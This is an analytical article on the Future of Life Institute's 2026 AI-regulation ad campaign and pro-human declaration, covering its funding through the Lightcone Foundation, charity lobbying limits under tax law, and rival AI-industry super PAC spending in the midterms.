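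The one-sentence clause on standards calls for "independent safety standards and rigorous oversight" to govern AI development. It doesn't specify who would write the standards, which systems they would cover or what would happen to a company that broke them.

### Who signed

The declaration has 908 individual signers and 313 organizations, according to FLI's website for it. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who had both signed the superintelligence statement, also signed the declaration, as did Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. The organizations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America.

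Signing doesn't commit anyone to much, because in the draft on the meeting's web page, signers agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. The list also includes Mustafa Suleyman, who had announced a team at Microsoft in November 2025 to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". Perhaps Suleyman thinks the team will stay within the conditions for lifting the ban. But if someone with that job can sign, the clause on superintelligence is less restrictive than it sounds, or at least open to different interpretations.

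### Are the principles too vague?

Many of the declaration's principles are too vague for a legislator to vote on, such as that the benefits of AI "should be shared broadly" or that AI should create "authentic value". HB 286, by contrast, was mild but specified which companies it covered and how large the fines would be. Nguyen wrote that the declaration's practical effects remained unclear, especially in elections.

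Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the text and defended it as a first step. She told Nguyen that people would have to force the government to act, and that "you start with a statement of principles". This is reasonable, because groups that disagree about almost everything else have to agree on aims before they can discuss a bill.

But the coalition left out some of the most contested questions in AI policy. No principle covers preemption, so people who want Congress to override state AI laws can sign alongside people who oppose that. The principles don't mention China, and they don't specifically address algorithmic discrimination, the subject of the Colorado law that Trump singled out in his executive order. A clause on discrimination would probably have driven some conservatives out of the coalition.

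The declaration is weakest on jobs, which is odd because the preamble and "Hands" are largely about them. The closest clauses are one on sharing prosperity and one requiring "democratic support" for decisions about how AI transforms work. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the largest US federation of unions, endorsed the declaration but attached a statement with its own demands, including stronger collective bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in how companies develop AI.

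The Tech Institute also disagrees with FLI about the technology. It wrote that AI "does not supersede the knowledge, experience, and hands-on work" that many jobs require, and that nobody should concede that its adoption is inevitable. Aguirre's warning about jobs assumes that AI will soon replace most of that work. Bargaining over how employers use AI may be enough to protect most workers if the unions are right, but probably not if Aguirre is, because employers would then have little reason to bargain.

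### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought the coalition together again on 15 September 2026 for the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day event in Washington. FLI says more than 650 people attended. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), the speakers included the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, clergy, and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

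The headline speakers agreed that AI needs tougher rules but disagreed about which ones. Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," he said (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). Bannon thought Congress would be too slow and wanted Trump to act alone. He also wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

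These plans are hard to combine. A treaty needs China's cooperation, and China would be less likely to cooperate with a country trying to cut off its entire supply of AI technology, though an embargo could conceivably serve as a bargaining chip. The declaration helped get both men onto the same stage, but it couldn't settle the conflict between their plans because the coalition had left foreign policy out of it.

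A smaller alliance between left and right had already broken up. Humans First, a group opposed to Big Tech's plans for AI, gathered activists from both sides in a New York church hall in March. A month later it relaunched as an organization of "grassroots conservatives", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Joe Allen, a senior fellow at Humans First, had attended the New Orleans meeting and told the group there that "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement". In an interview published when FLI was already running its ads, he told Nguyen that no amount of money or media would do it.

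### Are they too restrictive?

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said around the time of the assembly that he supported some guardrails but that companies, not Congress, should be responsible for safety. "If Congress just races in", he told CNN, the US would "lose the race to China". The declaration, by contrast, rejects "industry self-regulation".

Johnson's argument has some force against a pause or a ban, because the US could lose its lead if China didn't follow. It is much weaker against most of the other principles. Checking whether a chatbot makes teenagers suicidal would delay some products, but it probably wouldn't decide the contest between the US and China. His alternative also has a problem. NPR reported that leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for a slowdown, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Even well-meaning companies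 may therefore need a rule that binds all of them.

Some of the less prominent clauses could cause other problems. One would require an AI system that performs functions in medicine, law or therapy to meet all the duties of those professions, including informed consent and mandatory reporting. Companies might respond by refusing to let their chatbots discuss these subjects at all. That would protect some users but hurt people who can't afford a doctor or a lawyer and currently get useful answers from chatbots.

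### Present harms

Other critics think talk of superintelligence distracts from what AI is already doing. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that some people regard warnings of an AI apocalypse as another form of hype for the industry, and want society to focus on the technology's "human-scale impact". Merve Hickok makes a similar complaint about the neglect of civil rights.

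This criticism of the declaration is only partly fair. Just four or five of the 33 principles are mainly about very advanced AI. Most of the others, such as those on addictive design, personal data and labels for AI-made content, apply to products that people already use. But the declaration contains almost nothing about biased hiring software or the electricity that data centers use.

Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group whose AI adviser appears on the New Orleans list, rejects the choice. It holds that everyone who worries about AI is on the same side, and that the quarrel between people focused on ethics and people focused on safety hurts both. That view is more plausible for measures both camps can use, such as independent testing and liability, than when they compete for a legislator's limited time.

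### A mild slogan and a strong program

FLI's demands differ greatly in strength depending on where one looks:

| Where | What FLI asks for | What would satisfy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ads | "Regulate AI" | Almost any AI law, in any state |
| The declaration | 33 principles, including tests, liability and a conditional ban on superintelligence | Many new laws, mostly federal |
| The superintelligence statement | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it | A federal ban, and in practice similar bans in other countries |

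The declaration and the superintelligence statement both include the conditional ban, so the large gap is between the ads and everything else. Critics could accuse FLI of using a mild demand to win public support for a much stronger one. The gap also fits a change of strategy in the wider AI safety movement. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that the movement has only recently turned to the general public.

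FLI is open about its program. Hardin announced the declaration and promoted the ads in the same press release. People sign up for the declaration's mailing list on the campaign's website, and FLI states plainly on its take-action page that the development of superhuman AI must stop.

FLI argues that all this belongs to one cause. Aguirre called the declaration a "North Star" for the movement, and FLI's home page describes the ads as the start of a push for regulation "to keep AI safe and under our control". In New Orleans, he described the pursuit of human-level AI as a race to replace human work, and the pursuit of superintelligence as a race for power. On this view, a carpenter losing his job to a machine and a government losing control to one are early and late stages of the same process, so it makes sense to ask for both modest rules now and a ban on the most dangerous systems.

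This account of FLI's beliefs is coherent, but a viewer can agree with the ads without accepting all of it. FLI can point to its own poll, in which 69% of likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, but those voters were asked about superintelligence, which the ads never mention.

The charge would be more serious if FLI treated support for regulation as support for its whole program. After the November 2026 midterm elections, Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, said that "the pro-human movement is winning" because voters had "embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI" (Kleinman (2026), in *Statement*). Kleinman said voters wanted "strong and effective guardrails" and did not claim that they had voted to ban superintelligence. But the declaration FLI published to define what the movement stands for includes such a ban. By Kleinman's measure, electing a candidate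 who campaigned only for labels on AI-made videos could count as a win for the movement.

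## Who pays for the campaign, and what may a charity spend on such ads?

FLI, which describes itself as part of a pro-human movement, gets almost none of its money from the movement's supporters. In 2025, $45.2 million of FLI's $45.4 million in revenue came from the Lightcone Foundation, which FLI's own founders run. Most of that money probably came from a single gift of cryptocurrency.

### From Musk to Buterin

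FLI's first big donor was Elon Musk, who gave $10 million in 2015, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk. The money funded AI safety research grants. Musk may have paid in installments, because FLI's tax filings on ProPublica show only $2.1 million in contributions for that year. FLI raised $13.5 million from 2014 to 2020, so Musk probably provided most of it. FLI now refuses donations from companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence, and the *Finances* page on its website lists Musk's SpaceXAI as an example.

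Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave far more. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him half their coins as a promotion, and in 2021 he gave some to FLI. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, values the gift at $665.8 million.

FLI could not sell the coins for that much. Its tax filings show losses of $123.6 million on assets it sold in 2021 and another $90.0 million in 2022. If all those losses came from Buterin's gift, FLI ended up with about $450 million. (This is a rough figure, since FLI may also have lost money on other investments.)

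Most of it soon left FLI's accounts. FLI spent $379 million in 2022, more than 20 times as much as in 2021, and ended the year with only $11.8 million in assets. One grant of $162.6 million set up the Lightcone Foundation, according to Kindora, a database of grantmakers.

### The Lightcone Foundation

Lightcone works much like a savings account for FLI and its sister organizations. Its 2022 tax filing, on the website Siviq, lists no employees and four directors, all of whom are also FLI directors: Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn. Lightcone had $147.7 million at the end of that year, mostly in publicly traded securities.

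It has since sent a lot of the money back. Kindora lists a grant of $21.05 million to FLI, which is consistent with FLI's total contributions of $21.14 million for 2024. The following year's grant was $45,197,838, and all other donors together gave $36,821, according to FLI's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025.

FLI held $2.9 million in cash at the start of 2026, so it needed new money for a campaign of up to $8 million. That money almost certainly came from Lightcone too, though FLI's accounts for 2026 aren't out yet.

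Whether $8 million is a lot for FLI depends on what one compares it with:

| Compared with | Amount | $8 million as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLI's total assets, end of 2025 | $5.7 million | 141% |
| FLI's spending on marketing and communications, 2025 | $5.8 million | 138% |
| FLI's spending other than grants, 2025 | $19.5 million | 41% |
| All of FLI's spending, 2025 | $46.2 million | 17% |
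| Lightcone's assets, end of 2022 | $147.7 million | 5% |
| Buterin's gift, as valued in 2021 | $665.8 million | 1% |

The campaign was therefore a big commitment for FLI's communications staff, but FLI as a whole could afford it. FLI can't spend at this rate forever, though. Without investment gains or new gifts, Lightcone's $147.7 million would cover just over three years of grants the size of the 2025 grant.

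### Buterin's objection

Buterin said in a post on X that his past donation to FLI does not mean he agrees with its current political stance, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. He warned that big political campaigns about AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes, or to a global backlash if governments and corporations fight for control of the technology.

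This worry applies more to FLI's proposed ban on superintelligence than to "Hands". Governments would have to monitor AI developers closely to enforce such a ban, perhaps worldwide, whereas a law requiring safety tests for chatbots needs no unusual powers.

Buterin's objection also supports FLI's claim that he has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. He gave the money without conditions and can't take it back. The drawback is that FLI's directors need only convince each other, while a charity that depends on continuing donations, whether from many small donors or one large one, has to keep its donors happy.

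One of those directors, Jaan Tallinn, has also been a donor. FLI said on an earlier version of its finances page that donors did not influence its positions "with the exception of" Tallinn. It now describes him on that page as one of five directors, all bound by the same conflict-of-interest rules.

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, so he may have a lot of money at stake in AI policy. But FLI's most radical demand, a ban on superintelligence, would presumably hurt Anthropic, so self-interest is a poor explanation for it. Self-interest explains the demand for compulsory safety testing slightly better, because large companies can afford the tests more easily than startups.

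### Who bought the ads

FLI, a 501(c)(3) charity since 2014, almost certainly paid for the ads itself. Hardin named FLI as the organization launching the campaign and mentioned no other sponsor. The announcement doesn't include a "paid for by" line from the ads, which would confirm who paid.

Who pays matters because FLI has a sister nonprofit, Future of Life Action and Research, which could lobby without limit if it is a 501(c)(4). FLI's 2025 accounts don't give the sister's tax status. The sister doesn't seem to have been doing much before the campaign. FLI pays some costs on behalf of its sister organizations, and at the end of 2025 Future of Life Action and Research owed it $2,883, while another sister, the Future of Life Foundation, owed it $959,308.

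### No candidates at all

Under the strictest rule, charities are "absolutely prohibited" from taking part, directly or indirectly, in a campaign for or against any candidate for public office, according to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*. The ban has no exception for small amounts. A charity that breaks it can lose its tax exemption and may have to pay extra taxes.

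"Hands" and "Wisdom" seem permissible because they name no candidate. FLI came closer to opposing candidates when its launch announcement complained about "Silicon Valley-anointed candidates", but it didn't identify any of them, and a charity may talk about issues in an election year. FLI would have taken a much bigger risk if it had named a Senate candidate in Michigan and criticized that person's views on AI.

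### The limit on lobbying

By default, lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of what a charity does, and no fixed number defines "substantial". A charity that lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption and owe a 5% tax on that year's lobbying spending, according to the IRS. Managers who knowingly approved the spending may owe another 5%.

Most charities can avoid this uncertainty by choosing a test based on how much they spend. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the scale. In a given year, a charity may spend on lobbying:

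- 20% of the first $500,000 that it spends on its charitable purposes
- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of anything above that, until the total allowance reaches $1 million

A charity reaches the $1 million ceiling on lobbying when it spends $17 million ($100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $775,000). FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, so its allowance at that level is $1 million, or about 2% of its spending. A charity that spends $500,000 may use 20% for lobbying.

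Section 4911 of the tax code adds a tighter limit on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press lawmakers on specific legislation. A charity may spend only a quarter of its lobbying allowance on this, which for FLI is $250,000 a year.

A charity that exceeds either limit pays a 25% tax on the excess. It can also lose its exemption if its lobbying over four years exceeds 150% of the amount allowed. For a charity of FLI's size, that threshold is $1.5 million of grassroots lobbying over four years, so FLI couldn't treat the tax as a cost of advertising and keep spending.

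FLI doesn't disclose in its 2025 accounts whether it has chosen the spending test. It's eligible, since the main exceptions are churches and private foundations, and FLI is neither. It also has a good reason to choose the test, because the test defines lobbying narrowly. Under the default rule, the IRS might find it easier to argue that "regulate AI" is a call for legislation.

### Does "Hands" count?

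Under the spending test, an ad to the public is grassroots lobbying only if it does all three of these things, according to the eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, from the online edition of federal regulations:

1. It refers to specific legislation.
2. It reflects a view on that legislation.
3. It encourages people to take action on it.

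An ad can meet the third condition by telling viewers to contact a legislator, giving them a phone number, or providing a petition. It can also meet the condition without asking viewers to act, by naming a legislator who will vote on the bill and describing that person as opposed, undecided or the viewer's own representative. Naming a member of the committee that will consider the bill also meets the condition.

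"Hands" meets none of the conditions. Its closing words, "Protect what's human, regulate AI", don't refer to a bill or a specific proposal for one, so the ad can't reflect a view on either. It also doesn't ask viewers to contact anyone.

One example in the regulations is very close to this case. A charity publishes a pamphlet about the dangers of drugs, with a coupon reading "I support a drug-free America" for readers to send to their legislators. Many drug bills are pending, but the phrase isn't widely identified with any of them and the charity doesn't back a specific proposal. The pamphlet isn't grassroots lobbying, even though it asks people to write to their legislators, which "Hands" doesn't do.

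So if all the campaign's ads are like "Hands", FLI could spend the full $8 million without using any of its $250,000.

Charities often talk about smoking, pollution and poverty, and a rule that counted every demand for government action as lobbying would restrict a lot of ordinary public education. The current, narrower rule may still look like a loophole, because the ads plainly aim to get laws passed.

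FLI can also keep the expensive part of its persuasion separate from the part that counts as lobbying. On its take-action page, FLI invites people to sign up for "Action Alerts" to act "at the moment when it matters most". An alert asking subscribers to call a senator about a particular bill would probably be lobbying, but would cost almost nothing to send. FLI could then spend millions on making people care about AI and only a few thousand dollars on telling the most interested ones whom to call.

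The regulations restrict one version of this tactic. If a charity publishes material that takes a position on a specific bill, and later distributes it with a request to contact legislators, the charity may have to count up to six months of earlier costs as lobbying. This rule doesn't apply to "Hands" either, because the ad takes no position on a bill.

### If an ad named a bill

If FLI had made a version of "Hands" for Maine that praised a bill in the state's legislature, that alone would usually not have been grassroots lobbying. The regulations give the example of an article that praises a pending bill and recommends that the legislature enact it. The article isn't grassroots lobbying because it doesn't encourage readers to do anything about the bill.

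Collective Impact Forum's guide to lobbying includes an extra rule for paid mass media ads, such as those on television. An ad may count as lobbying if it runs within two weeks before a vote by a legislature or one of its committees. The bill must be "highly publicized", and the ad must reflect a view on the bill's general subject and either refer to the bill or encourage people to contact legislators about the subject. Frequent news coverage isn't enough to make a bill highly publicized, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Special Rule for Paid Mass Media Advertisements*. A significant part of the general public where the ad runs must know about the bill or what it would do, and few state AI bills could meet that test.

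FLI's 2025 video against the moratorium on state AI laws was probably harder to classify than "Hands", because it came out before a Senate vote on a specific provision. If the video mentioned the provision and FLI paid to broadcast it in the two weeks before the vote, the cost might have counted as lobbying.

If the Maine ad instead names the bill, supports it and ends with "call your legislator", it meets all three conditions, and its cost counts toward the $250,000. The table shows what FLI would owe if it had spent the campaign's money on such ads in a single year, with no other grassroots lobbying.

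| Ads that name a bill and ask viewers to call | Cost | Over the limit by | Tax at 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maine, spent and planned | $320,000 | $70,000 | $17,500 |
| North Carolina, as reported | $1.2 million | $950,000 | $237,500 |
| All five states, at the ceiling | $8 million | $7.75 million | $1.94 million |

Even the small campaign in Maine would have used up the year's $250,000 allowance for grassroots lobbying. The full campaign would have cost more than five times what FLI could spend on such lobbying in four years without endangering its tax exemption. If FLI had divided one year's allowance among the five states, it would have had less than one cent per resident.

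FLI couldn't easily get around the lobbying limits by giving the money to a 501(c)(4). Under tax rules, a charity's grant to a group that lobbies can count as the charity's own lobbying, unless the charity restricts how the group uses the money. Buterin's gift made FLI rich, but the money went into charities, so the limits still apply.

The law is therefore a good explanation for why the ads don't tell viewers to call a legislator about a bill, but not for why they are so vague about policy. FLI could have used the same 60 seconds to explain what independent safety testing is and why companies should have to do it. Such an ad would normally not have counted as lobbying, as long as it didn't ask viewers to contact legislators.

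### A few wealthy donors

Critics had complained about the money behind AI safety for years before the campaign. Fortune (2023) discussed policy fellows in Washington with funding from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Fortune described the program as an attempt "to sway government officials quietly from the inside", and many of the people who spoke to Politico about the program considered it a conflict of interest.

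The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) made a similar complaint. It reported that one of Joe Biden's top technology advisers had hired staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. The adviser and the staff had ties to a nonprofit that a major Anthropic investor funded.

Neither complaint fits FLI very well. Open Philanthropy has given FLI only $1.9 million, according to the EA Forum, and FLI says it refuses donations from Anthropic. Its television ads are also a public form of influence, not a quiet one. A better criticism is that a handful of directors can use one man's cryptocurrency windfall to buy a national "movement" that he doesn't fully support.

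The usual reply is that the AI industry's groups spend more. Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, raised $25 million in the first three months of 2026, about three times the maximum FLI said it would spend on the campaign. All of it came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Those donors have a direct financial interest in AI policy, while Buterin had no obvious way to profit from his gift to FLI.

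Some of the industry's money is also harder to trace. Its nonprofit for issue ads, Build American AI, doesn't have to disclose its donors, Axios reported when the group launched. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* describes industry figures insinuating, without evidence, that one AI safety group was secretly passing money through another.

Supporters of regulation also have undisclosed donors. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, had reportedly raised nearly $50 million by late February 2026. Its only disclosed donor at that point was Anthropic, which gave $20 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). By the end of June, the group had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

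FLI is more open about its donors than either group. Charities don't generally have to publish their donors' names, and the public copy of Lightcone's 2022 tax filing leaves them out. But FLI names Buterin on its website as its largest donor, and anyone can use its accounts to trace most of its recent income to Lightcone.

The comparison with the industry shows that both sides of the debate depend on rich donors, but not that FLI speaks for the public. More than 71,000 people signed FLI's statement on superintelligence, and one dollar from each of them would have nearly tripled what FLI received in 2025 from everyone except Lightcone. The signers may have been willing to give, though, because FLI reported no fundraising activities in its accounts for that year.

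## Who else bought ads about AI in 2026, and how much did they spend?

FLI was a small advertiser in the fight over AI rules. Super PACs backed by AI money spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That total, which includes groups that want more regulation and groups that want less, is about ten times FLI's $8 million ceiling.

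Some published totals are much larger because they measure something else. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) gives $250 million, but the cryptocurrency industry accounted for $170 million of that. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives more than $180 million, but that counts donations from AI companies and their executives to super PACs and nonprofits, not what those groups had spent.

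The table lists money promised, received and spent separately. For super PACs, "spent" means independent expenditures, such as ads, mailers and texts for or against a candidate.

| Group | Legal form | Main backers | Announced | Received | Spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Super PACs | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Over $140 million | $80.8 million | $37.6 million |
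| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) | Undisclosed | At least $10 million in ads | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Meta's groups | Super PACs | Meta | $45 million, then $65 million | Unclear | $1.9 million by June, perhaps more |
| Public First Action and its super PACs | 501(c)(4) and super PACs | Anthropic, others undisclosed | Over $80 million by the end of June | Mostly undisclosed | At least $23.3 million |
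| FLI | 501(c)(3) | Lightcone Foundation | Up to $8 million | Not separately reported | Undisclosed |

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future wants a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. Fortune (2025) reported that it started in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. It was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which raises a very large sum to reward friendly politicians in both parties and punish unfriendly ones. Leading the Future's affiliate Think Big works in Democratic races, and another affiliate, American Mission, supports Republicans. A third, Building the Future, began running ads in mid-October 2026 for candidates who favor data centers, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

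The group said it had raised more than $125 million by early 2026 and, with its affiliates, more than $140 million by April. Filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) show that its main super PAC took in much less, $50.1 million in 2025 and $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. The super PAC's total was still $75.1 million in early December, so it had raised almost nothing since March.

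Donors never paid some of the missing money. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna promised $50 million. They gave only $25 million. The announced totals may also include gifts to Build American AI, which don't appear in FEC filings. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) gives $125 million as the filed total from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders, but that figure probably counts the founders' $50 million twice, once under their names and once under the firm's.

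The network's reported spending totals differ mainly by date. Citation Needed's *Networks* reported $24.7 million in July, and the total reached $28.4 million by mid-October and $37.6 million by early December. Half of the final sum supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. Nearly all the rest, $8.2 million, went to opposing one Democrat running for Congress in New York, slightly more than the $8 million FLI was prepared to spend in five states.

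### The other issue ads

Build American AI was the industry's closest equivalent to Protect What's Human. It promotes federal regulation of AI in place of state regulation. Axios reported that at its launch in 2025, the group planned to spend "eight figures" on advertising by the following spring, or at least $10 million, compared with FLI's $8 million. It is hard to check whether the group kept to its plan, because nonprofits don't normally have to report issue ads to the FEC.

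The two leaders of Leading the Future said the ads would highlight "the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities". FLI had covered the same subjects in "Hands", with the opposite message.

The Alliance for Secure AI, a smaller nonprofit that wants safeguards on AI, also ran issue ads in 2025, with different versions for left-leaning and right-leaning audiences. FLI's ads "Hands" and "Wisdom" avoid party politics, though in Maine FLI aimed its ads at Republicans.

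AI companies also advertised themselves. *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Meta was running a 60-second commercial saying the "future is for everyone", and Anthropic was running one that found "hope in hard questions". These commercials responded to much the same unease that FLI's ads played on, but they didn't ask for any policy.

### Meta

Meta concentrated on state politics. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, a super PAC that fights state AI bills. In February 2026, Axios reported that Meta was putting $65 million into two more super PACs, Forge the Future, which backs Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which backs Democrats. That would bring the total to $110 million, unless the $65 million includes the $45 million.

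Little of this had visibly reached voters by the summer. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an unsigned online tracker, attributes $1.9 million in spending to Meta by 22 June. The true figure was probably higher, because groups that work on state races report to state authorities, and a tracker can easily miss their spending.

### Public First and Anthropic's condition

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First Action. The group supports AI safeguards and opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal rules to replace them. Of its three super PACs, Jobs and Democracy is for Democrats, Defending Our Values is for Republicans, and Public First is bipartisan.

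Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that the money could not be spent on elections.

That condition restricts less than it seems to. Of the money Public First Action said it had raised by the end of June, more than $60 million came from other donors. By Koltai's figures, the nonprofit passed $24.3 million to its super PACs. It could pay for all of that with other donors' gifts and still meet Anthropic's condition, but it could afford to do so partly because Anthropic was covering other costs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports no such restriction on that gift.

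Some critics suspect that Anthropic supports rules that would help its own business.

### Ads that don't mention AI

FLI's ads were about AI and named no candidate. The super PACs' ads were mostly about candidates and rarely mentioned AI.

Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns from the two rival networks. In Utah, Think Big ran an ad supporting the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both ads. Public First's affiliates did the same in Texas, promoting one candidate as a friend of Trump and another as his critic. None of these ads mentions AI. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) described a separate library of more than 175 ads from AI super PACs, most of which don't discuss AI either.

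The industry's super PACs and Public First both seem to have often avoided the subject of AI because they doubted it would decide many votes. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, said he was not convinced that AI was "a top priority for voters" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). The industry's super PACs may also have avoided it because their position is unpopular, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Public First had the popular position.

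A super PAC can discourage politicians from regulating AI by showing them that anyone who sponsors such a law will face millions of dollars in attack ads. The ads can be about whatever subject works best, so voters don't need to be thinking about AI. Kovacevich said the PACs were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Public First signaled that politicians who supported safeguards would get help.

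FLI's method depends much more on voters. "Hands" can influence a senator only if enough viewers come to care about AI and the senator notices. This is slower and less certain than helping to defeat someone, but it is more open, since viewers at least learn that the advertiser is worried about AI.

By the fall, many candidates were also running ads on the subject. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic ads about "tech accountability" in 136 races for Congress or governor, at an estimated cost of $60 million, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies, and its category is broad, including attacks on Jeff Bezos and on tax breaks for Meta. But even if only a quarter of the $60 million went to ads about AI, that would be $15 million, nearly twice FLI's maximum of $8 million.

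The different kinds of advertising overlapped in North Carolina, one of FLI's five states. Leading the Future spent $500,000 to help the Republican Laurie Buckhout in a House primary there, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Public First's Democratic affiliate spent about $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, more than FLI's reported $1.2 million for the whole state. An ad then attacked Buckhout for taking Leading the Future's support.

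### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, the state assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan in October 2025. Leading the Future soon began advertising against him through Think Big, at first about AI. In an early ad, it warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*.

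Then it switched to immigration. By January Think Big had spent $326,000 on an ad about Bores's former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the federal immigration agency, ICE. The ad accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE". City & State (2026) reported that his campaign sent Think Big a letter alleging "false and defamatory statements". Ties to ICE could do a lot of damage in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, but the charge was a strange one for this group to make, because one of its own donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir.

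Public First's Democratic affiliate joined the fight on Bores's side in February. In The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, a spokesperson said that candidates who champion AI guardrails "shouldn't have to stand alone against Big Tech". By June, the ads were hard to avoid. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five ads in one commercial break during a televised debate were about Bores. Think Big called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. His supporters responded with an ad in which a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC out to destroy him.

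Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Democratic assemblymember, who won 39% of the vote. Published figures for the AI money in the race range from $1.6 million to $27 million, depending on when the count stopped and which groups it covered:

| Count | For Bores | Against Bores | Groups included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To 19 February | $450,000 | $1.1 million | Leading the Future and Public First |
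| To early June | $5.5 million | $4.2 million | All AI super PACs |
| Whole primary, narrow | $13.1 million | $8.2 million | Leading the Future and Public First |
| Whole primary, wide | $19 million | $8 million | All AI super PACs |

The February figures are from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), and the June figures are from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The narrow count matches Sledge's figure of $21.3 million. It also fits NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, which puts Public First's spending at roughly $13 million. Rogelberg's wider count of $27 million probably also includes groups such as You Can Push Back, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen launched. Stan's figure of about $15 million for Public First alone doesn't fit either count.

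Even the narrow count comes to about $27 for each of the district's roughly 777,000 residents, compared with at most 26 cents per resident in the five states of FLI's campaign.

Bores's defeat is weak evidence that the attack ads worked. His supporters outspent his attackers by at least $5 million, and Lasher was the favorite and had $10 million in help from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The ads may mainly have made Bores better known in a crowded field, as NPR's reporters thought shortly before the vote.

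Lasher's win didn't give Leading the Future a friendly congressman either. He had cosponsored the RAISE Act, and in his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". By October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

If the aim was deterrence, though, Bores's loss mattered more than Lasher's views. Before the primary, Bores (2026) had written that a win would show other leaders "that the spending can be withstood". A state legislator with a similar bill might now conclude that sponsoring it invites $8 million in attack ads, but might also notice that Bores attracted at least $13 million in support. It isn't obvious whether his example would deter or encourage such a legislator.

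### The industry pulls back

CNBC reported in the summer that of the 28 candidates the super PAC Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting for their elections. A super PAC can produce a record like that by backing candidates who are already favored to win.

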